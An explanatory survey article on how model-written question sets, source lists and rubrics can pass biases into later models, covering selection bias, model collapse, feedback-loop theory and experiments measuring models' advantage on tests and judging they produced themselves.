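# Feedback loops when model-generated resources shape evaluation and training data

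## How a model-written resource can influence later models

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers also train and test these models with other material, such as exam questions, collections of sources, marking instructions and worked examples. People used to write or choose most of this material, but language models now produce a large part of it. If a model leaves something out or repeats something too often, later models trained on the material can develop the same flaw, and a test built from the same material may not reveal it.

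The *generator* is the model that writes or chooses the material. Its output becomes a *model-generated resource* when someone reuses it to test or train a model. The *target model* is the model being tested or trained, and a *judge* is a model that scores another model's answers.

### Question sets, source lists and guidance

One example of a model-written question set comes from *BenchBench*, in which Zheng and Liu (2026) gave several models short descriptions of a field, had each write a suite of questions, and tested a panel of models on the questions. The question-writing models produced 16,700 items in subjects from medicine to mathematics, of which about 15,000 remained after filtering.

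Models create source lists when they choose which works represent a field. *SurveyEval* (2025) tests systems that write academic literature surveys, including the references, by comparing their output on 38 topics with human-written surveys and reference collections. Models also choose sources on a far larger scale. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes pipelines in which a model rates documents for qualities such as educational value. Developers then train a small classifier on these ratings and use it to filter the training corpus.

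Guidance on what a judge should reward usually takes the form of a rubric, a list of criteria for marking an open-ended answer. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which a model drafts several rubrics for a task, keeps the one that best separates the sample answers, adds missing criteria and removes shallow ones. The team used the finished rubrics both to score leading models' answers and to train Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on health questions.

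### From experiment to routine

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early work, dating from 2022–23. The team, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used models to write 154 evaluation datasets. For most of these, one model wrote 5,000 statements that a person of a given description (such as "politically liberal") would agree with and 5,000 that the person would disagree with. A second model estimated how likely each "agree" or "disagree" label was to be right, and the team kept the statements with the highest estimates, up to 500 per answer.

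Crowdworkers then checked examples from 133 of the datasets. They rated the examples 4.4 out of 5 for relevance on average, and a majority agreed with 95.5% of the labels. The team also paid people to write their own versions of a set of multiple-choice questions on risks from advanced AI. For these questions, the workers judged 93% of the model's labels and 97% of the human ones correct.

The complaints were mostly about variety. "Many felt like barely changed or reworded examples of others," one worker wrote. Perez and colleagues noticed that their filter made this worse by sometimes selecting the most prototypical examples of a behaviour. They warned that a generator's biases would carry over into its tests, and that quality would drop in languages with little training text. Instructions also didn't always work as intended. When asked for statements that the philosopher Derek Parfit would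 reject, the generator produced ones that almost anybody would reject, such as support for slavery.

That study used older models, the largest with 52 billion parameters, and the team expected some of the failures, such as those on difficult concepts, to fade with better models. Generated tests have since become routine. In *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, Wang (2026) mapped 14,767 papers that introduce or update tests for language models. Model-generated material appeared in 15.6% of the 2022 papers and 49.5% of the 2024 papers, and the share has stayed near half since. These figures are approximate because a language model coded the papers, and Wang checked whether papers belonged in the collection but not whether their labels were right.

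### Why a generator returns to the same topics

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, describe training text as steeply skewed, with most items of knowledge appearing only rarely. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave sixteen open models neutral openings such as "Actually," and collected 256,000 continuations to see what models write when nobody names a topic. Programming made up 27.1% of the output of GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model family, and mathematics made up 24.6%. Religion made up 4.6% of the output of the Chinese DeepSeek family and under 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Qwen models repeatedly produced multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou tentatively attribute to exams in the models' training data.

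How often a model writes about a topic is a poor guide to its competence in that topic. GPT-OSS wrote about law less than 0.2% of the time, yet its results on law tests are not necessarily worse than those of other families. So a developer can't use a generator's own test scores to predict which topics its questions will miss.

Later tuning sharpens the habits. After the first training stage, developers commonly adjust a model using people's judgements of which answers are better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that raters still gave higher marks for helpfulness to the more typical text. They model the rating as true merit plus α times the log of the probability that the untuned model gives the answer, and estimate α at roughly 0.6. Write p(y) for that probability, u(y) for true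 merit, and β for the strength with which tuning holds the model near its starting point. The ideal tuned model then produces answer y with probability

q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ · e^(u(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β.

If α is positive, γ is greater than 1. Suppose two exam topics are equally worthwhile, and the untuned model picks the first twice as often as the second. The tuned model picks the first four times as often when γ = 2 and eight times as often when γ = 3.

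The tuning data matter as well as the method. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions. One branch learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, and after that stage its answers had lost 62% of their variety in meaning. A second branch started from this narrowed model and trained on a broader mix, and after the same stage its loss was 38%. Later stages reduced both branches to a similar level of variety. Some of the loss is welcome, because wrong answers disappear. When the researchers counted only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on a coding test and 83% on an instruction-following test.

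The prompt can make a model's output more or less varied. In one demonstration from *Verbalized Sampling*, five separate requests for a coffee joke produced the same joke each time, while a single request for five jokes with their probabilities produced five different ones. Open-ended prompts do not produce variety by themselves. When *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models write essays on anything they liked, the essays gravitated towards the same abstract keywords. A tightly specified prompt can limit how much the generator's habits shape the result. *SOMA* (2026), a test of how well models understand video filmed from the wearer's viewpoint, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write the questions and also tested it. The developers had Gemini fill in fixed templates, and used rules to take the right and wrong answers from existing annotations.

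The last factor is decoding, the rule that turns a model's probabilities into words. At every step the model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), and common rules either discard the low-ranked tokens or raise the "temperature", which flattens the distribution. In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5 for a random city in the world, and it nearly always gave Valparaíso, Chile. They trace such cases to the shape of the distribution, in which a few valid options hold most of the probability and the rest are scattered among invalid ones, so a higher temperature moves much of the probability to invalid ones. The losses also compound across steps. A cutoff rule that keeps 90% of the valid continuations at each of ten steps leaves only about 35% of them (0.9^10) within reach. Larger models did only slightly better.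 Still, in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), which had models write reviews, raising the temperature widened the topic coverage of OLMo models more than assigning them personas did.

### Errors and selection bias

An error is a fault in one item, such as a wrong answer key or a nonexistent source. A *selection bias* is a systematic difference between what a resource includes and the field it is supposed to represent. It can exist even when every item is correct.

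Suppose a generator writes a 100-question medical exam with 60 questions on the heart, for a clinic where heart problems are 10% of cases. Model A gets 90% of heart questions right and 50% of the others. Model B gets 70% of both. Model A scores 74 on the exam and Model B scores 70. If the questions were weighted to match the clinic's cases, Model A would score 54 and Model B would still score 70. An expert checking each question separately would find no errors, and a clinic choosing by exam score would buy the worse model.

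Let w be a topic's share of the exam questions, v its share of the field, and a the model's accuracy on it. The exam score differs from the model's true score by the sum of (w − v) × a over all topics. For model B that sum is zero, because B is equally accurate on every topic. The size of the error depends on how much a model's accuracy varies across topics, as well as on how far the exam's mix of topics differs from the field's.

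Human-made tests can have the same fault. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) examined ten benchmarks and found coverage so skewed that a few concepts dominate the average score. One of the most covered was English Premier League football.

However, whether a skew is a bias depends on what the resource is meant to represent. In the question set of *From Conversation to Evaluation* (2025), which a model wrote from real dialogues about software development, 53.7% of the questions concern programming interfaces and frameworks. Its developers reply that this is what programmers ask about. That is a fair defence if the test is meant to represent such conversations, but it would be a weak one for a test of software knowledge in general. It also matters whether a topic only has to appear or has to appear in the right proportion. The reviews in *Evaluating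 Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* could mention a topic and still fall well short of its share in human writing.

### Three routes to a later model

Developers can train the target model directly on the resource. *ARES* (2026) converts raw documents into 100,000 question-and-answer pairs, each with its own rubric, and uses them for reinforcement learning, a method that raises the probability of high-scoring answers. The Olmo 3 branch that learned from two other models' solutions is another example. This route is the easiest to document because the resource is part of the training data.

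**Selection by score.** A resource can also influence later models through its scores alone. In the medical example, a team that trains several versions of a model and keeps the one with the best exam result would keep A. Scores can also decide what a model trains on next. *RubricHub* (2026) offers about 110,000 model-written rubrics and applies them twice: first to filter candidate answers, so that only good ones become training examples, then as rewards in reinforcement learning. An answer gains nothing for a quality that its rubric omits. When a team uses a test only to choose between versions, the test's text need not enter the training data, and a search for copied questions would find nothing.

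People may publish a model-written resource, or something written with its help, and a web crawler may later collect the text for training. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that feeds many training sets, contained text that a model had written or edited. The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most connected. Model-written text can clearly enter the crawl this way, but developers filter the crawl before training, and these figures don't measure how widely any particular reading list or question set spreads.

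Survey research illustrates how this third route could make faults in model output harder to detect. Some researchers now use language models in place of human respondents, and *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) found the simulated answers too consistent and too narrow in range. The risk is hypothetical, but if someone republished these answers as equivalent to human data and a crawler collected them, the human reference data would contain model output. Comparing simulated answers with that reference would then no longer expose the faults.

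### When influence counts as a feedback loop

A *feedback loop* is a chain in which a model's output influences a later model, whose output influences the next resource. Calling a bias part of such a loop takes evidence for each link:

1. The resource differs systematically from a stated reference, such as a human-made test or a sample of the field.
2. The resource reached the later model by a known route.
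3. The later model shifted towards the bias because of the resource. Showing this takes a comparison model with the same training in every other respect.
4. The later model went on to produce a resource of its own, and the shift appears there.

Finding a suitable comparison model is hard because successive models learn from much the same web text and go through similar tuning, so they would share many topical habits even if no resource had passed between them. Kwon and Zou found mathematics and programming among the top five topics of every model family, and suggest that developers may include a lot of such text because popular benchmarks test those subjects. If so, benchmarks are shaping training data and, through that data, what models write. The study measured only what the models write, so this explanation remains conjecture.

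In Wang's collection, 22.2% of the papers combine model-generated material with scoring by a model, but this combination does not by itself establish a feedback loop. Most of those papers also use human or real-world material, and Wang points out that the labels cannot show whether the same model generated the material and scored the results.

A bias that passes from one model-written resource through a later model into the next resource can grow, shrink or stay the same, so evidence that it was passed on does not show that it grew. Telling these outcomes apart requires measuring the bias against the same reference in at least two successive resources.

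## Theory: when a bias grows, settles or fades

Once a later model has picked up a bias, whether the bias grows, settles or fades depends largely on how far each model's output departs from its training data and how much data from outside the loop arrives each round. An example with invented numbers is enough to produce all three outcomes.

### An illustration with two topics

Suppose 80% of a field consists of common topics and 20% of rare ones. A generator trained on material with this mix overproduces the more common topics when it writes its own, raising the odds of a rare topic to the power 1.5. Those odds fall from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 0.125, which is a share of 11.1%. If the next two generators each train only on the previous one's output and apply the same power, the rare share falls to 4.2% and then 0.9%. An even split would stay even, because its odds are 1, so this rule only enlarges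 an imbalance that already exists.

If half of each later round's training data is fresh real material and the rest comes from the latest generator, the second generator trains on a mix with 15.6% rare topics and writes 7.3%. The third writes 5.9%, and the share settles near 5.2%, with the training mix at 12.6%. At that point, the real data restore as many rare topics each round as the tilt removes. The bias has stopped growing, but it is larger than the first generator's, and more rounds won't reduce it.

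A bias fades only if the generator has no tilt. If the developers remove the tilt after the first round, the generator's output matches its training mix. When half of that mix is real data, the rare share then climbs from 11.1% to 15.6%, 17.8% and 18.9%, halving the gap to the real data's share each round. The share would stay at 11.1% if the mix were entirely synthetic.

Each tilted generator could also write a test. The table gives the scores on these tests for one fixed target model, which answers 90% of common-topic questions and 40% of rare-topic questions correctly.

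| Test written by | Rare share, synthetic data only | Score | Rare share, half real data | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, matching the field | 20% | 80.0 | 20% | 80.0 |
| First generator | 11.1% | 84.4 | 11.1% | 84.4 |
| Second generator | 4.2% | 87.9 | 7.3% | 86.3 |
| Third generator | 0.9% | 89.5 | 5.9% | 87.0 |
| Much later generators | near 0% | near 90 | 5.2% | 87.4 |

Someone reading the synthetic-only scores in order would see a gain of 9.5 points, although the model had not improved. The tests also become less sensitive to real progress. If developers raised the model's accuracy on rare topics from 40% to 60%, its score would rise by 4 points on the human test but by only 0.2 points on the third generator's test.

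The power of 1.5 corresponds to γ in the equation from *Verbalized Sampling*, where tuning on human ratings pushes γ above 1. It is not an estimate for any real model. It is only loosely equivalent to a temperature of about 0.67. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) explains that a lower temperature sharpens each next-token choice separately, which does not have the same effect as raising the probability of every whole answer to a power.

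### Sampling and the feedback bound

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) analysed what happens when people put a model's outputs online and developers later collect them as training data. Their running example is photo tagging. If two-thirds of a set of pictures of healthcare workers are tagged "nurse" and one-third "doctor", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two, a model that always gives its best guess will tag every new picture "nurse". Once it has tagged as many new pictures as there were in the original set, the nurse share of the combined set rises from 67% to 83%. A model that samples, answering "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time, leaves the share at 67%.

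The model that gives its best guess is right for 67% of the pictures, and the one that samples is right for only 56%. A team choosing by accuracy alone would therefore pick the best-guess model, which amplifies the bias.

In the general version, the first model trains on n₀ human-labelled examples. Each round adds m new human-labelled examples and k examples labelled by the latest model to everything collected so far, and the next model trains on the whole collection. A function φ measures the bias of interest, such as the share of "nurse" tags. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *uniformly faithful* with error δ if the trained model's expected bias stays within δ of its training data's bias, whatever labels those data carry. Their theorem then holds for every round, however many there are:

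|expected bias of the model − bias of the human data| ≤ ((m + k)/m) · δ

The proof follows the gap between the collected data and the human data. Call it b_t after round t, when the collection holds n_t examples. New human-labelled examples have no gap, and new model-labelled ones have a gap of at most b_(t−1) + δ. Averaging old and new examples gives

b_t ≤ (1 − m/n_t) · b_(t−1) + (k/n_t) · δ.

The human examples shrink the inherited gap, and the model's examples add to it. The two effects balance when the gap reaches (k/m) · δ. The next model can add one more δ, which gives the bound. If models label half of the new data, the bias cannot exceed 2δ. If they label 80%, the limit is 5δ. With no new human data, m is zero and there is no limit.

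The two-topic illustration fits this scheme if the request for a question counts as the input and the question's topic as the label. The tilt moves the rare share by at most about 9 percentage points in one round, so the bound for half real data is about 18 points. The actual drift, from 20% to 5.2%, is 14.8. (The illustration discards old data each round. If the data accumulated instead, the shares would approach the same values more slowly.)

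The theorem assumes that the human-labelled data and the inputs keep the same distribution over time, and that δ does not grow as the collection grows. The proof also treats each training set as a fresh draw from the current mixture. Taori and Hashimoto add that their set-up has a single model, which contributes a constant share of the new data, and that all its outputs go back into the collection.

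A model that has learned its data well and samples from what it learned will have a small δ. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) give a related argument for language models in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution p, the expected update is the average of ∇ log p(y) over those samples. That average equals the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the expected update is zero. Individual updates still move the model at random, but on average they don't push it towards its most probable answers.

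When their model did become more confident over five rounds, it was mainly because it trained on each answer twice. The rest of the increase came from a cutoff rule that discarded unlikely tokens. The cutoff's effect reinforced itself, leaving only the top token at 73% of steps at first and at 90% by the end. Writing test questions with a preference-tuned model and an ordinary cutoff also departs from exact sampling.

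Taori and Hashimoto's argument also applies in reverse: if a training method reliably produces models less biased than their data, the loop can reduce the bias over successive rounds.

### Three rates, and the slowest one wins

The bound allows each new model to add the same error for ever. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, examined the more hopeful case in which models make smaller errors as data accumulate. In their *contaminated recursive training*, each round adds new real data and new output from the latest model to the collection, nobody can tell the two apart, and the next model trains on everything. Three numbers describe the process:

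- p is the model's own rate. Trained on n real examples, the model ends up within a constant times n^(−p) of the true distribution.
- α is the real-data fraction, the share of each round's new data that comes from the real world.
- q is the bias-correction rate. If the real data are themselves skewed, the skew after t rounds is at most a constant times t^(−q).

Wang and colleagues prove that the distance from the truth falls at least as fast as t^(−min{p, q, α}), with an extra logarithmic factor when α equals the smaller of p and q.

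The inequality from the previous theorem helps to explain why the fraction α appears as an exponent. The collection grows by the same amount every round, so m/n_t is close to α/t. Without the δ term, each round therefore multiplies the inherited gap by about 1 − α/t, and the product of these factors shrinks like t^(−α). Old synthetic data never leave the collection, and each new batch of real data has a larger stock to dilute.

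The smallest of the three numbers sets the regime. For a model with p = 0.5 and unbiased real data, the process is model-limited if 60% of new data is real. Halving the error then takes four times as many rounds at the guaranteed rate, and a higher real share would not improve that rate. If only 10% is real, the process is data-limited, and halving the error takes 1,024 times as many rounds. If 60% is real but the real data has a skew that fades at q = 0.2, the process is bias-limited, and halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds.

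If nobody corrects the skew in the real data, the models converge on the skewed distribution. This limits what an *external anchor*, meaning data or judgements from outside the loop, can fix. A human-made test collection that underrepresents part of the field will pass on that skew however many rounds follow.

The theorem also requires a model's error to shrink to zero as its data grow. The tilted generator fails this condition because it turns a 20% share into 11.1% however much data it is trained on. Wang and colleagues also note that training objectives based on likelihood, including the cross-entropy normally used for language models, do not directly satisfy their assumptions.

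If every round adds the same distortion, the bias will probably settle. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) prove this in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. In practice, the process stops slightly early because the last steps are numerically unstable, and this leaves a faint blur. With a constant share of fresh data, repeated training converges to a single distribution. If half the data is fresh, half of that distribution is the true one blurred once, a quarter is blurred twice, an eighth three times, and so on. The blurring damages fine detail more than broad structure. Adding more fresh data reduces the compounding but leaves the blur of a single round, just as the tilted generator would still write about rare topics 11.1% of the time if all its training data were real.

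### Model collapse

Some information can disappear even when no generator favours common topics. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the progressive loss of information when each model trains on its predecessor's output *model collapse*. Rare cases disappear in early collapse, and by late collapse the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has little variety. They trace this to finite samples, models that cannot represent the true distribution, and imperfect training procedures. Finite samples alone are enough. If one item in a thousand concerns a certain topic and each generation writes 1,000 items, there is a 37% chance that a generation contains nothing on the topic. A successor that learns only from those items cannot bring it back. The topic's average share over many runs would not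 change, but in any one run topics drop out until only one is left.

Fresh real data change this result because they let a lost topic return. *Model non-collapse* (2025) proves that, for distributions over separate categories (the closest match to topic shares), collapse is avoidable if the chance that each batch contains real samples does not shrink to zero. Keeping old data can also help. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that test error grows with every round when synthetic data replace the earlier data, but levels off when the two accumulate. According to *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), accumulation can prevent collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided some standard statistical assumptions hold. The paper also constructs cases where those assumptions fail and collapse comes arbitrarily fast.

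*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that some degradation generally persists in a mixture unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero. Part of the disagreement is over what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. One counts any rise in error compared with training on real data, while another requires the error to grow without limit. The half-real loop in the illustration, which stays at 5.2%, has collapsed under the first definition but not the second.

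*Strong Model Collapse* also differs in substance, since it defines synthetic data as data whose distribution deviates from the real one. A generator that consistently produces the same topics creates such data, so the paper's pessimistic conclusions seem more applicable to selection bias.

Schaeffer and colleagues also ask how long total collapse would take. In the simple resampling model, the expected number of generations is proportional to the size of the dataset times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original distribution. For a dataset the size of the web, this allows trillions of models before total collapse, though they consider the loss of rare material a real threat. Chance losses would come much sooner in a question set with a few hundred items. A larger dataset does not protect against a tilt, which cuts the rare share from 20% to 0.9% in three rounds whether there are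 a thousand items or a trillion.

### When the real data shift too

*Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) describes three kinds of *model-induced distribution shift*, in which earlier models change the data that later models learn from. In model collapse, the outputs of earlier models become inputs to later ones. In performative prediction, a model's predictions become outcomes or labels, as when a lender's forecast helps decide who gets a loan. In disparity amplification, a model serves a group badly, members of the group stop using it, and later models have less data about that group.

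Disparity amplification undermines the assumption that human data stay fixed. If specialists in the rare topics stopped using the tilted generator and stopped contributing data, the rare share of the "real" half of the training data would fall below 20%. If it halved to 10%, the rare share of the generator's output would settle near 1.5% instead of 5.2%, a reduction of about 70%.

Wyllie and colleagues also measured how such shifts mislead an evaluator. They trained chains of image classifiers, each on labels from the one before. Accuracy stayed near 100% when measured against the preceding classifier's labels, but for two sets of coloured digits it fell by 10–15% over 40 generations when measured on held-out data from the original collection. They deliberately tested a worst case, in which all the synthetic data came from the immediate predecessor, but the error is the same as with the generated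 tests in the illustration. The reference drifts along with the models, so the scores don't show the drift.

### Material that people filter, edit and choose

Most of these results describe output that flows back without selection, roughly as when a crawler collects web pages. Several of their assumptions fail for question sets, source lists and rubrics, because people make these deliberately.

One difference is that the model in Taori and Hashimoto's analysis only labels pictures collected from the world, while a generator that designs an exam also chooses what the exam is about. The bound can still apply if the topic is treated as a label and the prompts stay the same. If a model also writes the prompts or the list of topics, the inputs change with each generation and the bound no longer applies.

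Filtering can undo the protection that comes from keeping old data. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, analyse a loop that retains all earlier data, including the original real sample, but admits only the new outputs closest to some target. Accumulation preserves variety without the filter, but with it the average moves to the target and the variance falls to zero as a power of the number of rounds. The problem arises when the reference material covers only part of the field, though the filter may look like good quality control because every item it keeps resembles that material. Perez and colleagues' filter, which favoured prototypical statements, applied a mild version of this pressure for a single round. The proof assumes normally distributed data and no fresh real data after the start, so it doesn't show how much new material would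 offset a narrow filter.

Selection by people has a similar effect. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that if users pick the outputs they like and developers retrain on those, the expected rating rises while its variance collapses. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume that users' tastes drift towards what the model shows them. If the training data is all synthetic, any item that starts out common enough in the output and popular enough with users eventually displaces the rest. Two teams with identical methods could therefore end up with tests on different topics because their first drafts differed. With a large enough share of reference data, the process reaches the same stable outcome from any starting point.

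Editing can also counteract a bias. In the illustration, an editor who required 20 rare-topic questions in every 100 would restore the balance in one round, regardless of the generator's bias. Wyllie and colleagues simulated such quotas in their chains of classifiers, and fairness improved on three of four datasets. On the fourth, a set of face images, the generator produced too few images of the smallest groups to fill the quotas.

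In all of these models, the bias passes through training data, so the feedback bound and the three rates don't apply when developers use a generated test only to choose between versions of a model. The effect on the next model then depends on how many versions they compare and how much those versions differ on the neglected topics, and the equations include neither factor.

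## Experiments on tests written by the models they rank

A team that uses a model-generated test to choose between models needs to know whether the test favours the model that wrote it. *Self-bias* is the advantage a model has on its own test, relative to a human-made test or to its rank on tests that other models wrote. Two studies from 2025 measured it, one with exam questions that have a single right answer and the other with translation, where quality is a matter of degree. In both, models usually did better on their own tests. Neither study trained a later model on anything the generators wrote, so the results cannot show whether the bias feeds back into later models.

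### Seven models write exams for one another

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models each write tests and then take all the models' tests. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further. Each received a description of the task and wrote 50 questions, with an answer key, for every sub-topic, such as algebra. For comparison, the researchers used two human-made tests, MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding.

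Raw scores on two tests are not comparable, because one test may simply be easier. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of K reference models on the same test:

relative performance of M = K × accuracy of M / (sum of the K reference models' accuracies)

self-bias of M = relative performance on M's own test − relative performance on the human test

Suppose a model answers 72% of its own questions correctly and the reference models average 60%. Its relative performance is 72/60, or 1.20. On the human test it gets 55% and the reference models average 50%, which gives 1.10. The difference, 0.10, is its self-bias. The model scored 17 points higher on its own test than on the human one, but 11 of those points come from its own test being easier. With a relative performance of 1.10, it would have scored 66% on its own questions, so self-bias accounts for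 the other 6 points.

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the reference models average 60%, these biases amount to about 6 and 3.5 points, which is enough to reorder models of similar strength.

The size of the self-bias also depends on how the generator is prompted. Yuan and colleagues later drew the reference models from a larger pool of 16, added a commonsense task and compared two prompting methods. The more elaborate method, in which the generator checks and corrects its own questions, produced a lower average self-bias than the simpler one in mathematics (0.121 versus 0.143) and language understanding (0.080 versus 0.115), and about the same in commonsense reasoning (0.110 versus 0.109). Across both methods and all three tasks, models' scores on the generated tests correlated with their scores on the human tests at between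 0.58 and 0.79.

### Wrong keys, familiar topics and familiar wording

Yuan and colleagues looked for the source of the advantage by letting the model supply one part of the test at a time and measuring how much its relative performance rose.

| Source of the advantage | What the model supplied | Mathematics | Share | Language understanding | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Answer key for human-written questions | 0.0921 | 67% | 0.0545 | 80% |
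| Question domain | Questions, which another model reworded and answered | 0.0247 | 18% | 0.0077 | 11% |
| Language style | New wording for human-written questions | 0.0205 | 15% | 0.0061 | 9% |

The shares are percentages of the sum of the three parts, which is larger than the total self-bias. The sum is 0.137 against a total of 0.103 in mathematics, and 0.068 against 0.058 in language understanding. The three effects must therefore overlap when they occur together, so a perfect answer key would not necessarily remove 67% of the self-bias in mathematics.

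The answer key matters so much because a model tends to make the same mistake when it writes the key and when it takes the test. In the generated mathematics tests, about 12% of the answer keys were wrong. Suppose a model writes 100 questions and gets 12 of the keys wrong. When it takes the test, it correctly answers 85 of the 88 questions with correct keys and repeats its mistake on 10 of the other 12. It scores 95, while a flawless model scores only 88 because its right answers to those 12 questions don't match the key.

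Yuan and colleagues also give a proof. For one question, let p_i(y) be the probability that model i gives answer y. If the model writes the key and later answers independently, the two agree with probability Σ_y p_i(y)². If model j writes the key instead, the probability is Σ_y p_i(y) × p_j(y). Averaged over T models, the self-written keys produce a score that is higher by

(1/2T²) × Σ_i Σ_j Σ_y [p_i(y) − p_j(y)]²

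A sum of squares can't be negative, so on average models score at least as well with their own keys as with each other's. The gain is zero only if all the models answer alike. An individual model can still score lower with its own key. For example, a model that picks the right option 60% of the time and the same wrong option 40% of the time agrees with its own key in 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²), but would score 60% with a key that is always right.

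The question-domain part is the closest of the three to selection bias, and it is small. But the generators had little freedom to select, because the task description fixed the sub-topics and each sub-topic received the same number of questions. A generator could favour certain kinds of algebra problem but couldn't replace geometry with algebra. A generator that also chooses the sub-topics could have a larger advantage, which this experiment doesn't measure.

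### A stand-in for people and a leaky baseline

Measuring the question-domain part properly would require people to reword and answer thousands of generated questions. Yuan and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini instead, so its errors affect the 18% and 11% shares. The estimate that 12% of the keys were wrong also comes from o3-mini. Two of the seven generators are OpenAI models too, and any mistakes they share with o3-mini would distort the estimates. The total self-bias and the label and style parts do not depend on o3-mini because they are based on the human tests and their original answers.

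The human-written tests are also flawed, because MATH and MMLU-Pro are public and some models have probably been trained on their questions. Yuan and colleagues checked for this with ConStat, which predicts each model's score on the human-written test from its scores on other tests and flags scores that are too high. ConStat flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding.

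Leaked questions from the human test make a model's self-bias look too small. In the earlier example, if leaks had raised the model's score on the human test from 55% to 60%, its relative performance would be 1.20 on both tests and its measured self-bias would be zero. Models that had not seen the questions would look weaker by comparison on the human test, so their measured self-bias would be too high. However, ConStat's predictions came from the generated tests, so it can't easily separate a leak from a real difference in what the two kinds of test measure.

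The average of 0.103 is more reliable than the figures for single models. The seven models in that comparison were also the reference group, so their relative performances on any test average exactly 1. The human baseline therefore cancels out of the average, regardless of any leaks. The 0.103 means that models scored, on average, 10.3% above the group's mean on the tests they had written themselves.

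### Translation tests with the author as judge

A translation has no answer key, so the test also needs a judge. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Self-Bias in LLM-Generated Translation Benchmarks*, studied what happens when one model both writes the test and judges the translations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 source texts for each language direction. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written each text scored its translations from 1 to 6.

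The main experiments covered translation into English from Bemba (spoken in Zambia), Aymara (the Andes), Luo (East Africa) and Kurdish. Xu and colleagues chose languages with relatively little training text because, for languages such as Chinese, the models rate one another's translations as almost perfect, so the scores differ too little to rank the models.

For each source text, the scores become ranks from 1 (best) to 3. Write θ(M, J) for model M's average rank when model J supplies the benchmark. Then

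self-bias of M = θ(M, M) − average of θ(M, J) over the other models J

Because 1 is the best rank, a negative number means that a model's own benchmark ranks it higher than the others do. A value of −0.1 is equivalent to moving up one place on one text in ten. The average ranks for translation from Bemba into English were:

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
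|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 |

Each model ranks first on the benchmark it wrote. In every column, the 95% confidence interval for that model's rank does not overlap the intervals for the other two. For Gemini, the formula gives 1.00 − (1.52 + 1.70)/2 = −0.61. (These ranks are averages over resampled data, and the direct estimate is −0.59.) Someone who needed a model to translate Bemba would choose a different one depending on which benchmark they consulted.

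Across the four languages, 11 of the 12 self-bias estimates were negative. The exception was Gemini on Kurdish, at 0.005.

Xu and colleagues then separated writing from judging. They kept the generated texts but replaced the judge with MetricX, an automatic scorer that estimates translation errors. The averages over the four languages were:

| Role of the model | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
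|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts, MetricX scores | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Writes the texts and scores | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

When the model that wrote the test also served as judge, the bias increased nearly sixfold for Claude but only by about a quarter for GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing the test and from judging compound. This conclusion is less certain than it looks, because Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed even more bias when they judged translations of human-written texts (−0.302 and −0.443) than when they did both jobs. The texts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it provides no evidence that writing the test added to these two models' bias as judges.

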